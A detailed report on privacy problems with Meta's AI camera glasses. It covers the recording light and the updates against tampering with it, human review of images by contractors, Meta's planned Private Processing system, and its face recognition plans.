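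The uncertainty also affects people who aren't being filmed. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a study of privacy tensions around camera glasses, describes how bystanders assume the camera is always on because wearers can start recording with a slight gesture or a spoken command. A phone in a pocket doesn't create that suspicion. Thorin Klosowski of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Sataua that people can't tell whether the glasses are recording unless they are "literally in front of them". None of the women CNN interviewed reported seeing a flashing light, although they had been in front of the glasses.

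## The recording light and Meta's measures against tampering

The recording light is the only warning that Meta's camera glasses give the people around the wearer. They can miss that warning because the wearer has disabled the light or because they don't notice it. During the summer of 2026, Meta concentrated on the problem of disabled lights, while European regulators complained mainly that people couldn't see the light even when it was working.

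### Photos, videos and AI requests

According to Meta's *Privacy, built in every pair*, the white LED blinks briefly when the wearer takes a photo and keeps blinking while they record a video. It has no off switch. Meta says the light signals that the wearer is capturing content "for your gallery", meaning photos and videos they can keep or share.

When a wearer asks Meta AI about something in view, the glasses take an image but don't save it to the gallery, and Meta says it automatically blurs any faces and number plates in the frame. Meta's description of this process doesn't mention the recording light. Biometric Update's *AI glasses reveal widening gap between Meta’s privacy safeguards and AI ambitions* points out that Meta's July announcement also didn't promise that the light would come on whenever the camera or microphones process information for an AI service.

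This means a bystander can't treat a dark LED as proof that the camera is off, though it doesn't prove that the light stays off during AI requests. CNIL, the French data protection regulator, warned in *Smart glasses* that such lights are absent for certain uses, although it was discussing smart glasses in general. The exception would become much larger if Meta sold its super sensing prototype, since its executives have reportedly considered leaving the light off in that mode.

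### The light of 2021 and the first check

When Ray-Ban Stories came out in 2021, Meta promised that the recording light would keep wearers from catching anyone nearby "off guard". *Ray-Ban Meta AI Glasses a Hit but Face Privacy Concerns* reports that regulators in Italy and Ireland asked Meta how the glasses complied with local privacy law, and that Ireland's Data Protection Commission questioned whether such a tiny LED was enough to alert people. Meta and EssilorLuxottica responded by enlarging the light and making it blink.

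Critics still thought the recording light was too easy to miss. In *Daily Beast* (2023), a news item from the American campaign group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), EPIC lawyer Calli Schroeder said it would be "shocking" for a bystander to notice such an indicator, let alone know what it meant, because people see little lights on other people's devices all the time.

Later models also check whether the light is covered. If it is, the camera won't work and the assistant asks the wearer to uncover it, McArthur explains in *Meta's AI-Powered Smart Glasses Raise Concerns About Privacy and User Data*. Meta (2026) dates this check to the "second generation" of its AI glasses, which could mean the 2023 Ray-Ban Meta, which succeeded Stories, or the 2025 model that Meta sold as Gen 2. Either way, Stories doesn't have the check.

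### The update of July 2026

Some owners disabled the light in ways this check missed. In a July 7 blog post (Fortune, 2026), Meta announced an update that switches the camera off when the glasses detect that someone has damaged or altered the light. Road to VR's *Meta Closes Smart Glasses Privacy Loophole With New Camera-Killing Update* reported that the update, version 26 of the glasses' software, was mandatory.

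The version 26 entry in Meta's *AI glasses release notes* (2026) lists more than a dozen improvements, including new photo effects and translation languages, but doesn't mention the change to the light. Meta does tell owners in the notes to keep their glasses and app up to date. A mandatory update presumably reaches most pairs eventually, but it can't reach glasses that stay offline.

Meta also said it would remove advertisements, posts and Marketplace listings for services that tamper with the recording light, and ban the accounts behind them. PPC Land, a trade news site, reported that the company was taking legal action against sellers, including those who operate outside its platforms. Meta's terms of service already prohibited owners from tampering with the light, but a market for modifications had developed anyway.

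By September 1, Meta had disabled the cameras on thousands of owners' glasses, according to *Meta disables cameras on thousands of tampered smart glasses* (Capelouto, 2026). Alex Himel, Meta's vice president of wearables, estimated that people had tampered with less than 0.1% of all glasses sold. For the seven million pairs sold in 2025, that would be fewer than 7,000.

The estimate presumably leaves out tampering that the glasses fail to detect. It is also a poor guide to how many wearers film people covertly, because they don't have to tamper with the light if the people they film are unlikely to notice it.

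### The August update and Connect

The July software still had a gap because the glasses checked the light only when a recording began. On August 27, Himel announced that the camera would also stop if someone covered the light during a recording. Bell (2026) noted in *Meta is closing a loophole that allowed people to record* that this was Meta's second privacy update in less than two months. A September 2 CBS News report on the change quoted an email in which Meta claimed that companies offering tampering services had shut down. This is plausible, since few people would pay for a modification that disables their camera, but Meta's statement is the only evidence for it.

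*Meta Moved Its Capture LED Check From the Start of a Recording* (Kuo, 2026) explains that a single check at the start uses very little power, whereas a continuous one has to keep testing the light while the glasses process video. The time between tests determines how much someone can film after tampering with the light before the camera stops. Meta hasn't published that interval or explained how the detection works.

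At Connect, Meta extended these protections to new models but doesn't seem to have added any new ones. After the keynote, Kashif reported a mandatory update for existing and upcoming glasses that continuously checks the light and disables the camera if the light is damaged. Meta had announced both measures before the event.

| Measure | Announced | Models | What the owner has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
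| Camera won't start while the light is covered | Before 2026 | "Second generation" onwards | Nothing |
| Camera switches off if the light is damaged | July 7, 2026 | Ray-Ban Meta, Oakley Meta and Meta-branded glasses | Install the mandatory update |
| Recording stops if the light is covered partway through | August 27, 2026 | Existing and upcoming glasses, with no breakdown by model | Install the mandatory update |

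It is unclear whether the original Ray-Ban Meta from 2023 received the July update. The release notes mention Ray-Ban Meta without specifying a generation, while Kuo's list of updated models includes only the second generation of Ray-Ban Meta. The Meta Ray-Ban Display runs separate software and isn't in either list.

### Tests of the new checks

On the day of the keynote, TechRadar's *'Not easily visible… particularly outdoors and in direct sunlight'* reported that independent testing had confirmed the August fix. The glasses no longer recorded if the tester covered the light at any point. This is better evidence than anything Meta has supplied, but the reported result was for a covered light, not a damaged one.

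The light still isn't tamper-proof. Kuo cited an August Engadget report of a cheap workaround that the glasses didn't detect, and it isn't clear whether Meta has since fixed that. Himel told Capelouto that the effort was "a cat and mouse game" and that he didn't expect it ever to end.

Kuo gave a good reason to believe him, which is that the glasses have to check themselves for tampering, while anyone trying to defeat the check owns the glasses and has unlimited time to modify them. Kuo pointed to an Apple patent application, published on August 13, as an alternative. It describes a device that announces a recording with a sound. A secure processor would generate the sound, and a separate microphone would confirm that it had played. That should be harder to defeat with ordinary software, but Apple hasn't released a product that uses it.

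In its July post, Meta claimed that no other camera had comparable protection. Google's smart glasses now have at least part of that protection. Pogorelec (2026), in *Google smart glasses privacy features cover wearers and the people around them*, reported in November that they also block capture when someone covers the recording light.

### Whether anyone notices an intact light

These checks protect the recording LED, which many bystanders may never see. Meta calls it "a light you can't miss" and says it did "significant testing" to make the LED visible even during the day, but the page with this claim gives no test results.

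Hamburg's data protection authority tested the recording light, and its commissioner, Thomas Fuchs, told the broadcaster ARD that it was too faint to be reliably visible in normal daylight (Carey, 2026, *Meta Glasses Face Growing Privacy Scrutiny Across Europe*). The authority followed this with a 53-page report dated September 10, for which it took the glasses apart and analysed the data that the companion app sent and stored. According to PPC Land's summary, the authority concluded that people near a wearer usually can't tell that the glasses are recording them.

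Other regulators have raised similar doubts without reporting tests of their own. CNIL considers such lights insufficient because of their limited range. Luxembourg's regulator, CNPD, adds in *Smart glasses* that their visibility depends on lighting and viewing angle.

Some evidence supports Meta. Tom's Guide's *This is the blink-and-you'll-miss-it sign that Meta glasses are recording* found the light bright enough to notice even in daylight. But the reviewer knew where to look and warned that people who don't own the glasses won't, so they can miss a light that is visible to someone checking for it.

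An informal test by New York Times reporter Brian X. Chen comes closest to that everyday situation. Pixel Envy's *Meta’s Ray-Bans Are Alarming for Privacy in Private Spaces, Not in Public* quotes his account of taking 200 photos and videos on trains, on hiking trails and in parks. Nobody looked at the light or confronted him. Chen pointed out that staring at a stranger's glasses would be rude, and he didn't question the people he filmed, so some may have noticed the light and kept quiet. If so, even a noticeable light may not lead many people to object.

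*Wearable AR in Everyday Contexts* (2025), an analysis of YouTube videos, helps explain why people miss the recording light. Owners of the Meta glasses complained that it was too subtle in daylight and said that people expect a recording light to be red. Meta says it considered many options before choosing white as the best combination of visibility and experience.

*Mind the Gap* surveyed 293 bystanders and 232 current or potential wearers in mainland China, and only 41.3% of the bystanders and 35.3% of the wearers considered the light sufficient. *Mind the Gap* also asked what was wrong with it:

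| Problem with the light | Bystanders | Wearers |
|---|---|---|
| Too small and easy to overlook | 41.6% | 43.1% |
| Invisible in bright surroundings | 38.6% | 34.1% |
| Meaningless to people who don't know it | 37.5% | 43.5% |
| Open to deliberate obstruction | 41.3% | 30.6% |

The researchers had first shown participants where the light was and explained what it meant, so these answers don't measure how many people would notice or understand it unprompted. The bystanders came from university mailing lists, and more than 80% of the participants had a degree, so the percentages may not apply to the general public. Wearers were no more satisfied with the light than bystanders were. People more familiar with the glasses rated it somewhat higher, but even current users rated it only around the middle of the scale.

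Meta seems to accept that many people don't know what the light means. It advises owners to show others how the light works, and by September 1 it was running a campaign on social media and billboards to explain it. These efforts could help people who notice the light and wonder about it, but not people who can't see it, such as on a sunny beach.

### Phones, sounds and shutters

Meta's best argument is that its glasses have a recording light, which many other cameras lack. The July post made this point about some phones and action cameras, and HotHardware's *Meta Smart Glasses Update Targets Privacy LED Tampering To Thwart Secret Recordings* agreed that the glasses therefore give people nearby more notice.

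This is true of the light alone, but nobody has to hold up a pair of glasses to film, so the light also has to replace the warning that a raised phone gives. Meta also cites laptop cameras as a precedent, but the light on the glasses has to alert strangers, while a laptop's light mostly alerts the person sitting in front of it, who usually owns the laptop and knows what the light means.

A sound when the glasses record would alert people who are looking elsewhere. In *Mind the Gap*, 71.7% of bystanders and 58.6% of wearers wanted one. Meta's glasses do make a shutter sound that the wearer can hear, but the company says a sound loud enough for people further away would be impractical. That objection is reasonable, since a loud beep at every photo would disrupt events such as weddings and annoy even guests who don't mind the camera. A physical lens cover would avoid the noise. *Rethinking Privacy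 Indicators in Extended Reality* (2025) cites earlier research by Koelle and colleagues, whose participants strongly preferred a visible lens cover to an LED because it assured them that the camera couldn't record.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, has asked for more than Meta offers. Its *Statement on Smart glasses* (2026), adopted on October 13, warned that the glasses allow "near invisible or hidden" collection of personal data. Telecompaper's *EU privacy board calls for smart glasses to make clear sign* reported that the board suggested bright LEDs, audio signals or voice cues. *EDPB says smart glasses makers can't rely on wearers to meet GDPR* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the board expects manufacturers, rather than their customers, to make sure bystanders get a warning. The Hamburg authority had put more of the legal responsibility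 on wearers, concluding that they must get permission from the people they record.

The EDPB's guidance isn't legally binding, as B.T.'s *EU-råd vil gøre smartbrillers optagelser mere tydelige* (2026) noted, so Meta doesn't have to add a sound. *2026 Smart Glasses Market Report and Adoption Statistics* (2026) found that 85% of US adults favoured a law requiring smart glasses to show a visual indicator when recording. Meta's glasses already have one, so such a law would change little for photos and videos unless it also specified how visible the light had to be.

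## Who can see wearers' recordings, and what Private Processing would change

A bystander who notices the recording light can tell that the wearer is filming, but not who else may see the result. That depends mainly on why the glasses used the camera. Photos and videos that the wearer wants to keep, which Meta's *Bystander Privacy* (2026) calls "active capture", normally stay on the wearer's devices. Images that the assistant uses to answer questions go to Meta, and contract workers have reviewed some of them.

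### Photos and videos the wearer keeps

A new photo stays on the glasses until the wearer imports it to a phone. According to Meta's *How media storage works with AI glasses*, the companion app holds the file in a temporary cache during the transfer, then saves it to the phone's ordinary photo library and removes it from the glasses. If the phone backs up its photos to Apple or Google, it will presumably back up this one too.

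The main exception is an optional setting called Cloud media. When it is on, Meta's servers keep a copy of each photo and video for 30 days, according to Engadget's August 2026 guide, *Are Ray-Ban Meta glasses a privacy risk?* Some features need the setting, including autocapture and sharing pictures with friends by voice command. If the wearer deletes a picture from the app's gallery, Meta deletes its copy too. Meta says it doesn't use the content of these photos and videos for advertising or AI training, whether Cloud media is on or off.

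A wearer can also share a photo with Meta after taking it. In a 2026 question-and-answer sheet for Sunglass Hut, an eyewear chain, Meta said it doesn't use photos stored in a phone's gallery to develop its AI, except those people then share with Meta AI or another service. The Decoder reported in 2025 that that service's privacy policy applies once a photo is shared. A photo that nobody at Meta could see may therefore become open to review if the wearer asks Meta AI about it.

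### What the assistant sends to Meta

Images that the glasses take for the assistant don't appear in the wearer's gallery, but Engadget found that Meta stores them. Contractors may then review them to help improve Meta's AI. UploadVR explains that Meta sends contractors a portion of the assistant's answers to visual questions. They rate whether each answer was useful or accurate, which requires seeing the picture, and they label what the pictures show.

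Until September 2026, wearers who wanted to use these features had little choice about this. On the day of the keynote, Bell reported that Meta would let them opt out of having images from the glasses used for training (*Meta will stop training its AI on 'visual data'*, 2026). Two days later, Bell added that the same setting affects whether workers can review the images (*How to stop Meta training its AI models*, 2026).

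Wearers can turn off a setting called "Store visual data from AI experiences". If they do, Meta says it won't store the images, show them to human reviewers or train AI on them, according to a summary of its help page in The News International's *Are strangers reviewing photos from your Meta glasses?* (2026). The assistant still works, although visual reminders may be less available. Meta has to process each image to answer a wearer's question, so the wearer is relying on the company to discard it afterwards.

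The opt-out also doesn't apply to images that Meta processed before the wearer changed the setting, or to pictures shared with Meta AI through Messenger or Instagram. Meta keeps some information about each new image, including text descriptions its AI has written. A description such as "a woman asleep on a sofa" would reveal much less than the photo, but it could still be private.

Voice requests have separate rules. Under Meta's *AI Glasses Voice Privacy Notice* (2025), the company stores recordings and transcripts by default for up to a year, and both software and "trained reviewers" process them to improve its products. Meta changes the pitch of recordings before reviewers hear them. The notice also covers background sound during a request, so a recording may include a friend talking at the same table.

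Sometimes the glasses start listening because they mistake another sound for "Hey Meta". Meta stores these recordings too, and deletes them within 90 days of detecting the mistake. Tom's Guide reported in *Meta sued over smart glasses privacy claims* that Meta removed the option to refuse voice storage in April 2025. Engadget found that wearers in the European Union can still refuse, while Americans can only delete their recordings afterwards.

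In summary, according to Meta and the guides to its settings:

| What the glasses collect | Where it goes | Used to improve Meta's AI? | What the wearer can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photos and videos in the gallery | The glasses, then the phone | No | Nothing needed |
| The same, with Cloud media on | Also Meta's servers, for 30 days | No | Turn off Cloud media |
| Images for AI requests | Meta's servers | Yes, by default | Turn off "Store visual data from AI experiences" |
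| Voice requests | Meta's servers, for up to a year | Yes, by default | Delete them afterwards; in the EU, refuse storage |

Meta also collects data about the devices themselves. A Meta help page divides this data into "Essential Data", which the company always uses, and "Additional Data", which wearers can choose whether to share. Essential Data includes battery status, crashes, and when and how often someone uses the glasses.

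A wearer who wants to know who can see a picture may have to read two privacy policies, a voice notice and a help page. The Supplemental Meta Platforms Technologies Privacy Policy covers data from the glasses, and the general Meta Privacy Policy covers data from the companion app. The current British version of the supplemental policy took effect on October 12 (Meta, 2026), and the Canadian version dates from June 29.

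### The Swedish investigation

Most wearers probably hadn't read any of these documents when the Swedish newspapers Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten published an investigation on February 27, 2026. Their reporters and Naipanoi Lepapa, a freelance journalist in Kenya, interviewed more than 30 employees of Sama, an outsourcing company whose workers in Nairobi labelled data for Meta. Several had annotated images, video or speech for Meta's AI, but some had worked on other projects, so not all of the interviewees had seen footage from the glasses.

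The workers described and categorised what appeared in the pictures and videos. The Decoder reported that several told the journalists about clips of people leaving the bathroom naked, changing clothes or having sex. Some said they had seen bank cards. Fortune (2026) quoted one worker as saying of the people in the videos, "I don't think they know, because if they knew they wouldn't be recording."

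Meta told Engadget that it sometimes uses contractors to review content people share with Meta AI, "as many other companies do", and that it filters the data to protect privacy. The Sunglass Hut sheet gives shop staff nearly the same answer to use when customers ask about "private moments". eWeek's *Meta AI Glasses Footage Reviewed by Humans, Including Intimate Moments* reported that the filtering includes blurring faces, but that sources in the investigation said it doesn't always work. Even when it does, a video of someone undressing is still harmful, and the person's home or tattoos may identify them.

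It is less clear how such intimate footage reached Nairobi. Asking the assistant about something in view normally produces a single image, but the workers described video. Some of it may have come from Live AI, a mode in which the assistant receives video from the camera during a conversation. A wearer who forgot to end the session could have walked into the bathroom with the camera on. Other wearers may have shared a stored video with Meta AI without expecting a person to watch it. Both explanations fit Meta's claim that contractors see only what people share with the assistant, but they also suggest that Meta counts as shared some footage that many wearers wouldn't think they had shared.

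News reports differed on how much choice wearers had. Fortune wrote that the footage came from users who had opted into data sharing for AI training, while The Decoder wrote that users couldn't turn the processing off. The Decoder's version fits better with Meta's decision to introduce an opt-out that September. Wearers could avoid review by not using the camera with the assistant, but the assistant was one of the main reasons to buy the glasses.

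People who are blind or have low vision had the least choice in practice. Meta has heavily promoted the glasses to them, and Engadget noted that they may rely on the assistant more often than other owners. Someone who asks the glasses to read a bank letter aloud has to show Meta the letter. Engadget advised owners not to use the AI features with personal documents, but reading such documents is one of the most useful things the glasses can do for a blind person.

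The workers' accounts are good evidence that people at Sama saw intimate footage. Several workers described similar things, and Meta confirmed the kind of review that would have exposed them to it. The accounts don't show how many wearers were affected or how much of the footage was intimate.

### The end of Sama's contract

Less than two months after the investigation appeared, Meta ended its contract with Sama. On April 16, Sama issued redundancy notices to 1,108 workers in Nairobi. TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends* reported that most of them worked on the contract Meta was ending, a major one for content and data annotation. So not all 1,108 had watched footage from the glasses, though many news reports implied that they had.

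Meta said it cancelled the contract because Sama didn't meet its standards, according to The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract*. Sama replied that it had met every standard Meta required and that nobody had told it otherwise. Digital Trends reported that a Kenyan workers' organisation believed Meta wanted to silence staff who had spoken publicly about the reviews.

The timing makes the organisation's suspicion reasonable but doesn't prove it. Meta doesn't seem to have said publicly which standards Sama failed to meet. If it considered the interviews a breach of confidentiality, it might have called that a failure to meet its standards, and both explanations would be partly true. Whatever Meta's motive, other contract workers who see something disturbing now have a strong reason to keep quiet.

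Human review continued after the contract ended. Engadget's guide, published about four months later, still described contractors who review and label images from the glasses. Gizchina's *Ray-Ban Meta Glasses Have a SERIOUS Privacy Problem You Should Know About* (2026), published on August 25, also warned owners that contractors could review footage they sent to Meta AI, and cited a Guardian investigation from earlier that month. The first real change for wearers was the opt-out in September.

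In response to the investigation, Kenya's data protection authority opened its own formal investigation. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office wrote to Meta and called the situation "concerning", according to Digital Trends. The Next Web counted both as regulatory investigations, but a letter asking for an explanation is a much smaller step than a formal investigation.

### The American lawsuit

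In March 2026, owners of the glasses filed a proposed class action in California, accusing Meta of misleading them about privacy. Their complaint, which Fortune quoted in July, alleges that workers in Kenya viewed material that included footage of people using the bathroom, having sex and handling financial information.

The case may depend more on what Meta told its customers than on what the workers saw. Meta can point to its terms, including a voice notice that had mentioned trained reviewers since at least July 2025, although it covers speech rather than images. The plaintiffs can reply that few people read such notices and that Meta sold the glasses with assurances about privacy. Engadget's reporter, who had covered the glasses since 2021, found that Meta doesn't make the possibility of human review clear when someone uses an AI feature. That helps the plaintiffs, though a court may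 decide that disclosure elsewhere is enough.

Some public criticism went further than the evidence. Tom's Guide rejected the idea that the glasses constantly record and send everything to Meta, since only material the wearer shares with the assistant may reach reviewers. But it also thought most users don't realise that reviewers may see this material.

The suit was still a proposed class action at the time of Connect. If the judge certifies the class, the plaintiffs will represent a much larger group of buyers, and Meta could have to pay considerably more. The bystanders in the footage didn't buy the glasses, so a claim that Meta misled its customers would do little for them.

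### Why ordinary encryption isn't enough

The September opt-out depends on Meta keeping its word. Private Processing is supposed to reduce that dependence by preventing Meta from reading requests. Meta first announced it for WhatsApp in April 2025. PPC Land (2026) reported that in May 2026 the company also used it for Incognito Chat, a private way to talk to Meta AI. On September 23, the day of the keynote, Pritam Shah and Oskar Linde of Meta published an engineering post about bringing it to the glasses.

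WhatsApp already encrypts messages so that only the sender and recipient can read them. But Barczentewicz explains in *Meta AI's Incognito Chat* that this doesn't help when the recipient is an AI model on Meta's own computers. The server must decrypt a question for the model to answer it, so whoever controls the server could normally read the question too.

Meta's solution is to run the model inside a confidential virtual machine. A server's operator can normally look inside any virtual machine running on the server. In a confidential one, the processor encrypts the memory with a key that stays inside the processor, so the operator's software can read only scrambled data. Engineers call the protected area a trusted execution environment. The WhatsApp version uses AMD processors and Nvidia graphics chips that support this.

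*The Day the Provider*, a legal analysis of the WhatsApp system, contrasts confidential computing, where the provider claims it can't read customers' data, with ordinary cloud computing, where customers have to decide whom they trust not to read it.

### One question, from the glasses to the answer

Suppose a wearer asks her glasses, "What did the mechanic say about my brakes last week?" Recalling past conversations is one of the uses Meta has in mind, though it hasn't promised this particular feature. *Meta locks itself out of user data on its AI glasses* (Pogorelec, 2026) described how the system would handle such a request.

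The glasses first need to show that they belong to a genuine user without revealing which one. They do this with anonymous credentials, which work like tokens for a fairground ride. The attendant can see that a token is valid but not who bought it. The glasses collect credentials in advance, at random times, because if they fetched one immediately before every question, Meta could match the two by their timing.

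The request then has to reach Meta without revealing the wearer's IP address, which identifies her internet connection and often her approximate location. The glasses encrypt the request and send it through a relay run by another company. The relay receives her IP address but can't decrypt the request. It forwards the request to a gateway at Meta, which receives the relay's address instead of hers and chooses a confidential virtual machine to handle the question.

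Before sending anything personal, the glasses check that machine. The hardware supplies credentials to prove that the machine is a genuine protected environment, and identifies the software running on it. The glasses compare this software with a public ledger of every version Meta uses for the service, and won't connect if it isn't listed. Meta can add entries to the ledger but isn't supposed to be able to change or remove old ones, and outside witnesses help confirm this.

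This check makes it much harder for Meta to quietly replace the software with a version that copies everyone's questions. The glasses would reject a version missing from the ledger, and if Meta recorded the altered version there, outsiders could find it. But the check confirms only that the software matches a ledger entry. Someone still has to examine the software to find out whether it leaks data, by design or by mistake.

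Once the machine has passed the check, the glasses send the question in encrypted form, and the machine decrypts it inside the protected memory. To answer, the machine also needs the record of last week's conversation, which Meta stores in encrypted form. The wearer's device supplies the key each time. The machine decrypts the record and searches it without moving it to an ordinary database, because even an encrypted database can reveal patterns, such as someone looking up the same entry every night.

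If the machine has to use another machine, it must check that machine before sending it any data. The answer then returns to the glasses. If the system needs to store new information, the machine encrypts it with the wearer's key before it leaves the protected area.

Contractors would have nothing to review in such a system, because Meta itself couldn't read the images or recordings. Meta would also lose the training data and some of its ability to fix faults. Pogorelec noted that engineers can't inspect the machine's memory when something goes wrong. These losses make the plan a substantive change from existing practice.

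### What Meta or an attacker could still learn

Private Processing would hide what a wearer asks much better than the fact that she uses the glasses. Under its current rules, Meta would still automatically collect data on when and how often she uses them. At the gateway, it would presumably also see when encrypted requests arrive and roughly how large they are. The relay is meant to prevent Meta from connecting those requests to her account, but Meta might be able to do so if the company running the relay secretly shared its records.

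The system also can't protect information after it leaves. If the wearer asked Muse, Meta's AI agent, to book a table, the restaurant would need her name and the booking time. If she asked it to send a message, the recipient could read the message. A thief with her unlocked phone might be able to read her stored history, since her device supplies the key.

The protection depends on the chips. A flaw in AMD's or Nvidia's hardware could expose data inside the protected area, and people with physical access to the servers, including Meta's own staff and contractors, would have the best opportunity to exploit it. The design is meant to limit the damage by making it hard to find a particular user. An attacker who wanted one politician's questions wouldn't know which machine was handling them and would have to attack the whole system. That should make a targeted attack more difficult and easier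 to detect, but a successful attack on the whole system could affect many people at once.

Ordinary programming mistakes may be a more common danger. Software often logs its activity so that engineers can find faults, and careless logging could record part of a user's question. Meta's technical white paper on the WhatsApp system has sections on logging and server monitoring, so the company's engineers have at least considered the problem.

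### Outside reviews of the WhatsApp version

Meta has let outsiders examine the WhatsApp system. NCC Group (2025), a British security company, reviewed the version that summarises people's unread messages. It assessed the overall design and whether Meta's privacy assurances applied, then the details of the implementation. It examined the relay connection, the check on the server's hardware and software, the public ledger, the graphics chips and the logs. It also reviewed the instructions Meta gives the AI model, because protecting the hardware does not ensure that the model is well instructed.

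NCC Group reviewed most of the places where such a system could leak and published its report, which is much better than asking the public to trust a blog post. But Meta has since extended the WhatsApp system to whole conversations with its assistant, and the review doesn't cover software that engineers wrote later.

Meta's white paper describes the WhatsApp system as "stateless", meaning that it doesn't keep a user's data after finishing a request. An attacker who breaks in therefore shouldn't find messages from earlier requests. The glasses, however, are supposed to remember conversations and moments over long periods, so their system would need permanent storage, a way to search it and keys that people won't lose. These additions create new opportunities for mistakes and need their own review before anyone treats the WhatsApp audits as evidence that the glasses are safe.

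Whether wearers would have a choice is also an open question. When it announced Private Processing, Meta (2025) promised that using Meta AI in WhatsApp, including the features that rely on Private Processing, would be optional and that the app would make clear when a feature used the system. Similar notice would matter even more on glasses without a screen, where wearers may have no easy way to tell whether Private Processing is handling a spoken question.

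### What Meta had not decided

At Connect, wearers couldn't yet use Private Processing, and Meta had set no release date beyond "later in the year". *Meta’s Smart Glasses PR Cleanup Campaign Is in Full Swing* (Pero, 2026) reported on September 28 that Meta hadn't rolled it out or decided which features would use it.

How much Private Processing changes will depend on which features use it. The Swedish investigation concerned images that wearers had sent to the ordinary assistant. If Meta used Private Processing only for new memory features, a picture sent with a question about a plant or a letter would still go through the existing system. Contractors could review it unless the wearer had found and turned off the setting that allows this. If Meta used Private Processing for every visual question, it would remove the cause of the complaint for people who never open the settings.

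Meta has a reason to prefer the narrower option, because it uses people's questions and pictures to improve its AI. The engineering post mentions live transcription, long-term recall and searches that draw on the wearer's situation. All three involve very personal information, and many people would probably refuse to use them if Meta could read the results. Meta therefore has a stronger commercial reason to protect these features than to protect the simple questions wearers already ask.

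Private Processing protects wearers but not the people they film, as Pero also pointed out. If a wearer's AI request includes footage of a friend, it might keep contractors from seeing her, but only as a side effect of protecting the wearer, and she would have no way to check or insist on it.

The planned memory features could leave bystanders worse off. To remind a wearer what a mechanic said about the brakes, the glasses must first record or transcribe him. Meta might be unable to read the record, but the wearer could search it for years, and the mechanic would have no key to see or delete his own words.

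## Face recognition and continuous sensing

The planned memory features are part of a wider worry about what the glasses may do next. A man who secretly films a woman today usually doesn't learn who she is unless she tells him. Since 2025, news reports have revealed that Meta was working on two features that could change this: face recognition, which Meta called NameTag internally, and super sensing, a mode in which the glasses would observe everything around the wearer all day. Meta had released neither when it held Connect.

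### From a face to a name

Face recognition software compares lists of numbers rather than pictures. One program finds any faces in the camera's image, and a second crops each face and usually straightens it so that the eyes are in a standard position. A neural network then converts the cropped face into a list of several hundred numbers, called a template. Developers train the network on many photos of each person until it produces similar templates for photos of the same person and dissimilar ones for photos of different people.

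The software then compares the new template with every template in a stored set and gives each pair a similarity score. A common score is the cosine of the angle between the two templates, treated as vectors. If the highest score is above a threshold, the wearer gets the name attached to the matching template. A low threshold produces more wrong names, while with a high one the glasses will often fail to recognise a friend in poor light.

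The software can't check whether someone is in the stored set until it has made a template of that person's face. So even a system that recognises only the wearer's friends has to scan strangers' faces too.

### Whose faces the glasses would know

The New York Times reported that Meta was considering at least two stored sets of faces. Road to VR's *Meta’s Reported Plan to Add Facial Recognition to Smart Glasses* lists them as those of people connected to the wearer on a Meta platform, and those of people the wearer may not know who have a public account on a service such as Instagram.

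With the first set, the glasses would mostly supply names the wearer already knows or has forgotten. That could greatly help a blind woman who wants to know which of her friends has just come into the room, giving her roughly what sighted people get by looking. The first set still carries some risk, because people accept friend requests from near-strangers and may not want those contacts' glasses to recognise them years later. The second set is far more dangerous, and would give wearers an ability that no sighted person has. A man could look at a woman on a train, learn her name and open her account, where he might find her friends and her workplace. Strangers rang Dilara for weeks after a pickup video exposed her phone number, and these glasses might let a harasser contact a woman without asking for her number.

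A larger set also produces more mistakes. Suppose the software wrongly matches two different people once in every million comparisons, and each template takes up two kilobytes. These figures don't come from tests of NameTag.

| Stored set | Number of templates | Average false matches for each face scanned | Storage needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wearer's contacts | 500 | 0.0005 | 1 megabyte |
| People with public accounts | 500 million | 500 | 1 terabyte |

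A developer could reduce the 500 false matches by raising the threshold or by showing only the best match. But if the person on the train has no public account, the best match will be somebody else.

Limiting face recognition to people the wearer knows would not satisfy most of the readers who answered a poll in Horne's *Meta’s smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize* (2026). Of those who voted, 68% rejected face recognition altogether, 14% would accept it with that limit, and another 14% were happy with it in general. The poll had just 69 votes, all from people who chose to take part, so it is weak evidence of public opinion.

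### The New York Times report and the memo

Meta shut down Facebook's face recognition system in 2021, citing "growing societal concerns". In May 2025, 404 Media's *Well, Well, Well* cited a report by The Information that Meta was working on face recognition for its Ray-Ban glasses.

The name NameTag became public on February 13, 2026, when Kashmir Hill, Kalley Huang and Mike Isaac of the New York Times described internal Meta documents. The feature would let wearers identify people and get information about them through Meta's AI assistant, and it might launch before the end of the year, according to the summary of their report in Biometric Update's *Meta plans launch of facial recognition to smart glasses*. Pixel Envy's *Meta Plans to Add Facial Recognition to Its Smart Glasses* says a document from May 2025 described a plan to offer the feature first to attendees of a conference for the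 blind, then to the general public. Meta didn't offer it to the conference attendees in 2025.

Most of the anger was about Meta's planned timing. Employees in Reality Labs, the company's hardware division, wrote in a memo that Meta would launch during a "dynamic political environment". They expected that the civil society groups most likely to attack the company "would have their resources focused on other concerns".

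The memo is damaging because it treats opposition as something to avoid rather than answer. It also makes the conference plan look worse. Blind people have a real use for the feature, but starting with them would have made critics seem indifferent to disabled people, and Meta's employees were evidently thinking about critics. Still, the memo records what some people in one division wanted at one time, and doesn't show that Meta's leaders had approved a launch.

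In the months before June, Meta said publicly that it had no such product. Kaspersky's *Meta vs. privacy* quotes the company as saying that competitors offered this type of face recognition and "we do not", and that it would take "a very thoughtful approach" before releasing anything. This was true of the features owners could use, but it didn't cover what Meta was building.

### The coalition letters

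Campaigners objected twice, despite the memo's prediction that they would be too busy. Consumer Federation of America's *Over 60 Civil Society Groups Oppose Meta’s Plan to Integrate Facial Recognition* (2026) announced the first letter on March 31. Sixty-four organisations sent it to Congress, enforcement agencies, Meta and EssilorLuxottica.

The better-known letter, addressed to Zuckerberg, followed on April 13. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) led it with its Massachusetts and New York affiliates. Biometric Update reported that the ACLU and 75 other groups signed, but the text published by the ACLU of Massachusetts (2026) lists 75 signatories, including the ACLU. Eleven of them are the national ACLU and its state affiliates. The rest are varied and include teachers' unions, groups working against domestic violence, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Electronic Frontier Foundation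 (EFF). The Consumer Federation of America signed both letters, so adding their totals would count it twice.

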